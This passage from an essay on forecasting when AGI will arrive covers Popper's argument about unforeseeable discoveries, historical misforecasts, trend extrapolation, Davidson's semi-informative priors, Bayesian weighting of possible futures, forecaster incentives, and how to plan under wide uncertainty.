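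People also remember successful predictions much better than failed ones. If 100 people each make a bold forecast with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will succeed, and those five will seem unusually skilled. The 2021 scenario is more impressive than one lucky guess because it made many claims, but nobody has graded all the other scenarios from that year. It is easy to find failed forecasts that resemble the more recent successes. One forecaster on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong about the year, but closer than the researchers who said 2054.

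### Accuracy and long-range views

The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether accurate short-range forecasters tend to agree about the distant future, which would be a good reason to adopt their view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

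That comparison concerns existential risk rather than the date of AGI, and most of the short-range questions weren't about AI. The AI Digest survey is a closer test. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. The survey covered only one year, and 90% of the participants expected such machines by 2040, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of people who think AGI is several decades away.

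The tournament's participants spent four months discussing their forecasts, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

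## How to weigh a confident forecast when breakthroughs cannot be foreseen

A forecaster who predicted every benchmark correctly could still get the date of AGI wrong. If AGI needs something that nobody has invented yet, such as a good way for models to learn on the job, its date depends on when somebody invents it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict such inventions.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked Marxists and others who claimed to know where history was heading. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will discover. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as finding the claim about discoveries "convincing in itself". Describing a discovery in full detail requires having already made it. For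 example, anyone who could write down today exactly how a machine will learn a lawyer's job over six months could start building the machine.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that scientists mostly make conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". They can predict an eclipse outright only because the solar system, unlike any modern society, is isolated and repetitive. He also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which may change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. METR's time horizons and spending on chips both follow trends in this sense.

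Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* discusses two replies to Popper's argument. The first is that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline, as some did at the start of the twentieth century when they predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The second, which the author prefers, is that Popper's key step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, then nobody knows them now, but this doesn't prove that the future holds any. The author still expects plenty of surprises because there have always been some.

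The second reply is more useful for AGI. Some people who expect AGI by 2028 think larger versions of present methods will be enough. If so, AGI doesn't need a discovery and Popper's argument doesn't apply. Only evidence about AI can show whether they are wrong. Others expect automated researchers to find whatever is missing. They are predicting a discovery in outline, as early believers in television did, and the weak part of their forecast is the date.

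### Long dates can be wrong too

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, lectured in Leicester on how physicists had learned to turn one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in Nature, records his warning that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in The Times and thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could split an atom of some element and release two more neutrons, each split could cause two others. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942, a little over nine years later.

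Accounts of Rutherford's words differ. Badash (1986) quotes a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", and within those limits Rutherford was right. In another version, he thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a useful scale, which was wrong. Szilard was right about the mechanism but couldn't have given a date either, because he didn't know which element would work. He first suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. Chemists in Berlin didn't split uranium until the end of 1938.

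Working on a problem doesn't necessarily help someone predict when it will be solved. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in December 1903. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* includes his later comment that he had since "distrusted" himself and "avoided all predictions". Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* cites a 1903 New York Times editorial that predicted a working flying machine would take between one million and ten million years.

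People remember such stories because they are embarrassing, so they don't show that breakthroughs usually come early. Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake when he predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years, which was too early. If nobody can foresee a discovery, nobody can be sure that it is two years away or 30. A forecaster who accepts this should spread the forecast over a wider range of dates, whatever its median.

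The table shows the effect on two invented forecasters at the end of 2026, one with a median of mid-2028 and the other with a median of 2050. Each first gives a two-thirds chance that the true wait is within a factor of 1.5 of the median wait, and then widens that to a factor of 4. (The spread is even on a logarithmic scale, so half the median wait is as likely as twice the median wait.)

| Median | Two-thirds range for the wait | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 |
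|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028, confident | 1 to 2¼ years | 76% | Practically none |
| Mid-2028, unsure | 4½ months to 6 years | 58% | 9% |
| 2050, confident | 16 to 36 years | Practically none | 98% |
| 2050, unsure | 6 to 96 years | 4% | 74% |

The two still disagree a lot, because Popper's argument doesn't determine where either should put the median. But after widening their forecasts, each has to take the other's date seriously.

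### Predicting a total without predicting its parts

An insurer can estimate next year's fire claims without knowing whose house will burn. Technological progress can be predictable in the same way when it comes from many small improvements. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with the actual costs. Long-term trends were consistent enough to be useful, although the method used no information about the inventions behind them.

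Their basic model works on the logarithm of cost, which changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the error grows with time. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and a forecaster has *m* years of data, the typical error *τ* years ahead is

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from estimating the slope with limited data. With shocks of 15% and 20 years of data, the cost should typically be within a factor of about 1.5 of the forecast after five years, 1.8 after ten and 2.6 after 20. With only three years of data, the ten-year figure rises from 1.8 to 2.7.

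Forecasters who rely on AI's faster trend since 2024 have just under three years of data. If AI progress behaves like these costs, uncertainty about the trend's slope contributes as much to the error in a three-year forecast as all the shocks during those three years.

Solar panels are the best example of a predictable total. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, and after 1980 the cost fell by about 10% a year. Using the record of all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. But coal shows no long-term price trend over 150 years, and the cost of nuclear power doubled or tripled. Some of the other technologies' trends also changed suddenly. These changes weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts on average, but a forecast for a single technology could still be far off.

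Extrapolating a trend also works only for the quantity measured. A trend in solar panel prices can predict the price in 2030, but not when somebody will build a commercial fusion plant. Likewise, a trend in time horizons can predict future time horizons, but it gives a date for AGI only if AGI arrives once horizons are long enough. If AGI also needs a separate ability that nobody knows how to build, horizons could keep doubling on schedule indefinitely without producing it.

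### Starting from ignorance

Someone who has no idea how AGI will come about can still estimate a starting probability from how long people have been trying to build it. Davidson (2021) develops the best-known version of this method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost, and counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field.

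He begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident to be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace started by treating every possible daily chance of sunrise, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Applied to AGI, the rule gives a 1/(*f* + 2) chance of success in the next year after *f* years of failure.

Laplace's rule gives absurd answers for a hard project. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year chance to 99%, although nothing about the project had changed.

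Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a more realistic first-year chance of 1/*k*. This is like adding *k* imaginary earlier attempts, one of which succeeded. After *f* failed years, the chance of success within *n* more years is

*P* = *n* / (*k* + *f* + *n* − 1)

Davidson's central choice for *k* is 300, and he considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2. By the end of 2026, the field will have gone 70 years without achieving AGI.

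| First-year chance | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.7% | 12% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 1.2% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 6% |

Seventy years of failure lowers these chances less than people often assume. With Laplace's rule, the yearly chance falls from 1/2 to 1/72, but with a *k* of 300, it falls only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who always thought AGI was very hard has therefore learned little from its absence so far, and has to base a very low probability mainly on that original belief.

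Years may also be the wrong unit for counting attempts to build AGI. In his report, Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. In the last case, an attempt is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. On his assumptions, this amount grew tenfold about every 3.6 years between 1956 and 2020. At the recent rate of tenfold growth every two years, each year contains almost twice as many attempts as the historical average.

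Faster growth in inputs accounts for much of the increase. Davidson also gave nearly half the weight to a forecast in which someone spends $100 billion on a single training run by 2036. Most of the rise from about 10% to 15% comes from counting failures from a later date. If AGI needs at least as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, which he puts at about 10²¹ operations, then failures before developers had that much are not evidence about whether it is possible now.

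After combining the methods and allowing for a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

Davidson warned that his method ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Five years later the same omission could make them too low, since the formula counts GPT-6 Astra and a 1950s draughts program equally, as failures to reach AGI.

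### Which past cases to compare

The first-year chance depends on what kind of thing AGI is. Davidson considered four reference classes, or sets of past cases, and worked out what each implied. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to his figures.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| An ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 0.5% to 1.7% |
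| A transformative technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 1.2% |
| A development that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 1% |
| A notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | 0.8% |

Davidson thought the first class was the most informative. He listed 11 successes, with a median wait of 75 years, but the list leaves out the fields that failed. The third class assumes that only two comparable transformations have ever happened. The conjectures have the best data, but he trusted them least because proving a theorem may be nothing like building AGI.

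The rate for conjectures may also be out of date. It reflects centuries of work by human mathematicians, but Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Even if many of those proofs contain errors, the old rate is a poor guide to how long a conjecture will stay open now. If AI speeds up other research as much, the rates for technologies will become unreliable too.

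A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless, arguing that AGI never had a clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues in his report that nobody has to believe in literal trials. He says the same mathematics describes a forecaster's uncertainty about how much total effort AGI will need, and that the results depend more on the inputs than on the idea of repeated trials. This answers the objection about trials, but Davidson acknowledges that the inputs are still largely personal judgements.

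For 2028, the choice of class makes little difference, because all four give less than 2%. Anyone who puts the chance at 20% must be relying mostly on evidence about present AI systems. Raising a probability from 1% to 22% multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 28, so "extraordinary evidence" here means evidence 28 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Years of steady progress on many kinds of work might provide evidence that strong, though a single good benchmark result couldn't.

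### Mixing three futures

A forecaster who can't tell which view of AI progress is right can give each some weight. The numbers in the next table are illustrative, and another person could reasonably choose very different ones.

| Future | Weight | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 in that future | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research accelerates | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| The present trend continues | 45% | 15% | 6.75% |
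| Progress stalls | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 22% |

Two-thirds of the total comes from a future the forecaster thinks is unlikely. So two people who agree that AI research probably won't accelerate could still disagree about 2028 if one gives acceleration a 25% chance and the other gives it 5%.

Suppose a report like METR's on Anthropic appears. The forecaster estimates how likely such a report would be in each future, say 0.6 if research is accelerating, 0.3 if the trend is continuing and 0.1 if progress is stalling. Multiplying each future's current weight by the likelihood of the report in that future gives 0.15, 0.135 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.315, gives the new weights.

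| Future | Old weight | Likelihood of the report | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research accelerates | 25% | 0.6 | 48% |
| The present trend continues | 45% | 0.3 | 43% |
| Progress stalls | 30% | 0.1 | 10% |

The chance of AGI by 2028 rises from 22% to 35%. It is still possible that progress will stall, because a report can be wrong or describe a speed-up that soon ends.

If no such report had appeared, the forecast should have fallen to 16%, by the same calculation using the chance of *not* seeing the report in each future (0.4, 0.7 and 0.9). A forecaster who would raise their estimate after good news but wouldn't lower it after silence isn't treating the news as evidence. When people say a result has moved their dates closer, readers can ask which result would have moved them further away.

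Two people can read the same report correctly and still disagree. The next table changes only the starting weights.

| Starting weights: accelerate, continue, stall | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 45%, 50% | 11% | 18% |
| 25%, 45%, 30% | 22% | 35% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 41% | 50% |

The 60% may be the least certain number. If the chance of AGI by 2028 with acceleration were only 30%, perhaps because faster research didn't help models learn on the job, the middle forecaster's estimate would start at 15% and rise to 21%. That estimate depends as much on how much acceleration would help as on whether it is happening.

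### The forecaster as evidence

Most people can't check a laboratory's data, so they have to decide how much to learn from the fact that somebody has given a date. The same arithmetic applies. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance by 2028 and then hears a chief executive predict it. If executives would say this 90% of the time when AGI was close and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the statement is only 1.5 times as likely in the first case, and the reader's estimate should rise to 27%. If a different speaker would say it 50% of the time when AGI was close but only 10% of the time otherwise, the estimate should rise to 56%. (These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

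Commercial motives matter because they change these rates. A laboratory that needs money for chips benefits when investors think AGI is near, so its leaders might predict that whether or not it is true. Sceptics can have incentives too. A scientist raising money for an alternative to language models benefits if investors think language models are a dead end, and a commentator who has said for years that progress will stall has a reputation to protect. Ilya Sutskever may well be right that scaling has given way to research, but that view also suits a new company that can't outspend OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone is lying, but a forecast is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a laboratory says its own progress has slowed or a well-known critic moves their date earlier.

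An industry's forecasts can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They list shared information, herding and vested interests among the reasons experts can be biased, but still recommend using expert opinion alongside historical data.

Insiders know things that other people don't. Popper's argument applies to discoveries that nobody has made, and a laboratory may have made one without announcing it. Szilard assigned his 1934 patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, so for years a newspaper reader would have known only that Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as moonshine. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have used models that the public hasn't seen. This gives them an advantage in forecasting the next six months or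 year, which fits the fairly good short-range record that Todd found for company leaders. It helps much less with a discovery that the laboratory still has to make, as with Wilbur Wright, who knew as much about flying machines as almost anyone but was wrong by 48 years about when people would fly.

Staff at AI laboratories are also not a random sample of qualified researchers. Suppose there are 1,000 such researchers, of whom 20% expect AGI soon. If half of those believers join the laboratories but only a tenth of the others do, the laboratories employ 100 believers and 80 others. About 56% of their staff then expect AGI soon, even though nobody has changed their mind. Selection can work the other way in a university department that attracts people who dislike the laboratories' methods. A majority in either place is therefore weaker evidence than a similar majority among everyone qualified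 to judge.

Agreement can come from shared sources as well. Williams writes that many people in AI, AI safety and the rationalist and effective altruist communities have "coalesced" around the view that superintelligence is imminent. He doesn't think this discredits them, since they include AI pioneers and people with good forecasting records, and the companies have built a fast-growing industry on technology that works. But people who read the same reports and talk to each other don't provide separate confirmation. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

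*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters who are individually as accurate. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasters count as 1.9, and 2,000 count as almost exactly two. A large crowd still averages out careless individual mistakes, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares.

Counting one source twice has a similar effect. Suppose the forecaster in the mixture example reads METR's report, then reads another group's forecast that relies on that report. Treating the forecast as new evidence of equal strength would raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 35% to 45%. The other group's forecast should change the estimate only as far as it adds its own data or better reasoning.

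Large surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask, but the answers can depend heavily on the question. AI Impacts' results for tasks and occupations, for example, were 69 years apart. Listing years or probabilities in a question may also sway people by suggesting what a reasonable answer is.

The uncertainty in a date forecast by a survey should therefore be at least as large as the difference between the dates that two fair wordings of the question produce. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more reliable, since a bias in the question affects both surveys.

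### Acting on a wide distribution

Farmer and Lafond warn that a single forecast date can be dangerous if people take it too seriously when the uncertainty is large. A plan needs the probabilities of different outcomes, though often only roughly. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs *C* and would save *S* if it arrived by 2028. Preparation is worth its cost when the probability is above

*C* / *S*

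If a government could spend $10 million on emergency plans that would prevent $200 million of damage, the plans would be worth making at any probability of AGI above 5%. Ministers wouldn't need to settle whether the probability is 22% or 35%, but the difference between 22% and 0.5% would matter because 0.5% is below the threshold. Davidson's central starting estimate gives 0.5% when it ignores how capable present systems are.

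The same rule is a reason to avoid drastic bets. Someone who gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 also gives a 65% chance that it won't. If they spend their pension now because they expect money to stop mattering, they will probably regret it. Keeping the pension and learning to use AI tools works tolerably well either way.

Williams similarly thinks that because none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, the possibility that they are wrong should weigh heavily on collective decisions. But governments need not adopt every measure that believers in imminent AGI propose, since some would do serious harm if AGI came late. A permanent restriction on research needs a much stronger case than a rule requiring companies to report accidents.

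A government that waits for better evidence could act too late. If a safety agency takes two years to set up, a government that starts when AGI is one year away will be a year late. The government could instead start early with the slow and cheap parts, such as hiring specialists and drafting rules, and postpone the expensive ones. Setting up the agency early would waste some money if AGI took 30 years, but the staff could work on less capable systems in the meantime.

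Popper's answer to an unknowable future was "piecemeal social engineering", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as pursuing one specific goal at a time, so that people can notice unintended effects and correct them. For AI, a government might require outside testing of the largest models for two years, then check the results and the cost before extending the rule. This method suits the slower forecasts well, since they would leave time for many rounds of correction. If AI research accelerates sharply, one round might take longer than the change it was meant to manage. A government that takes this possibility seriously would need shorter reviews and the power to act between them.
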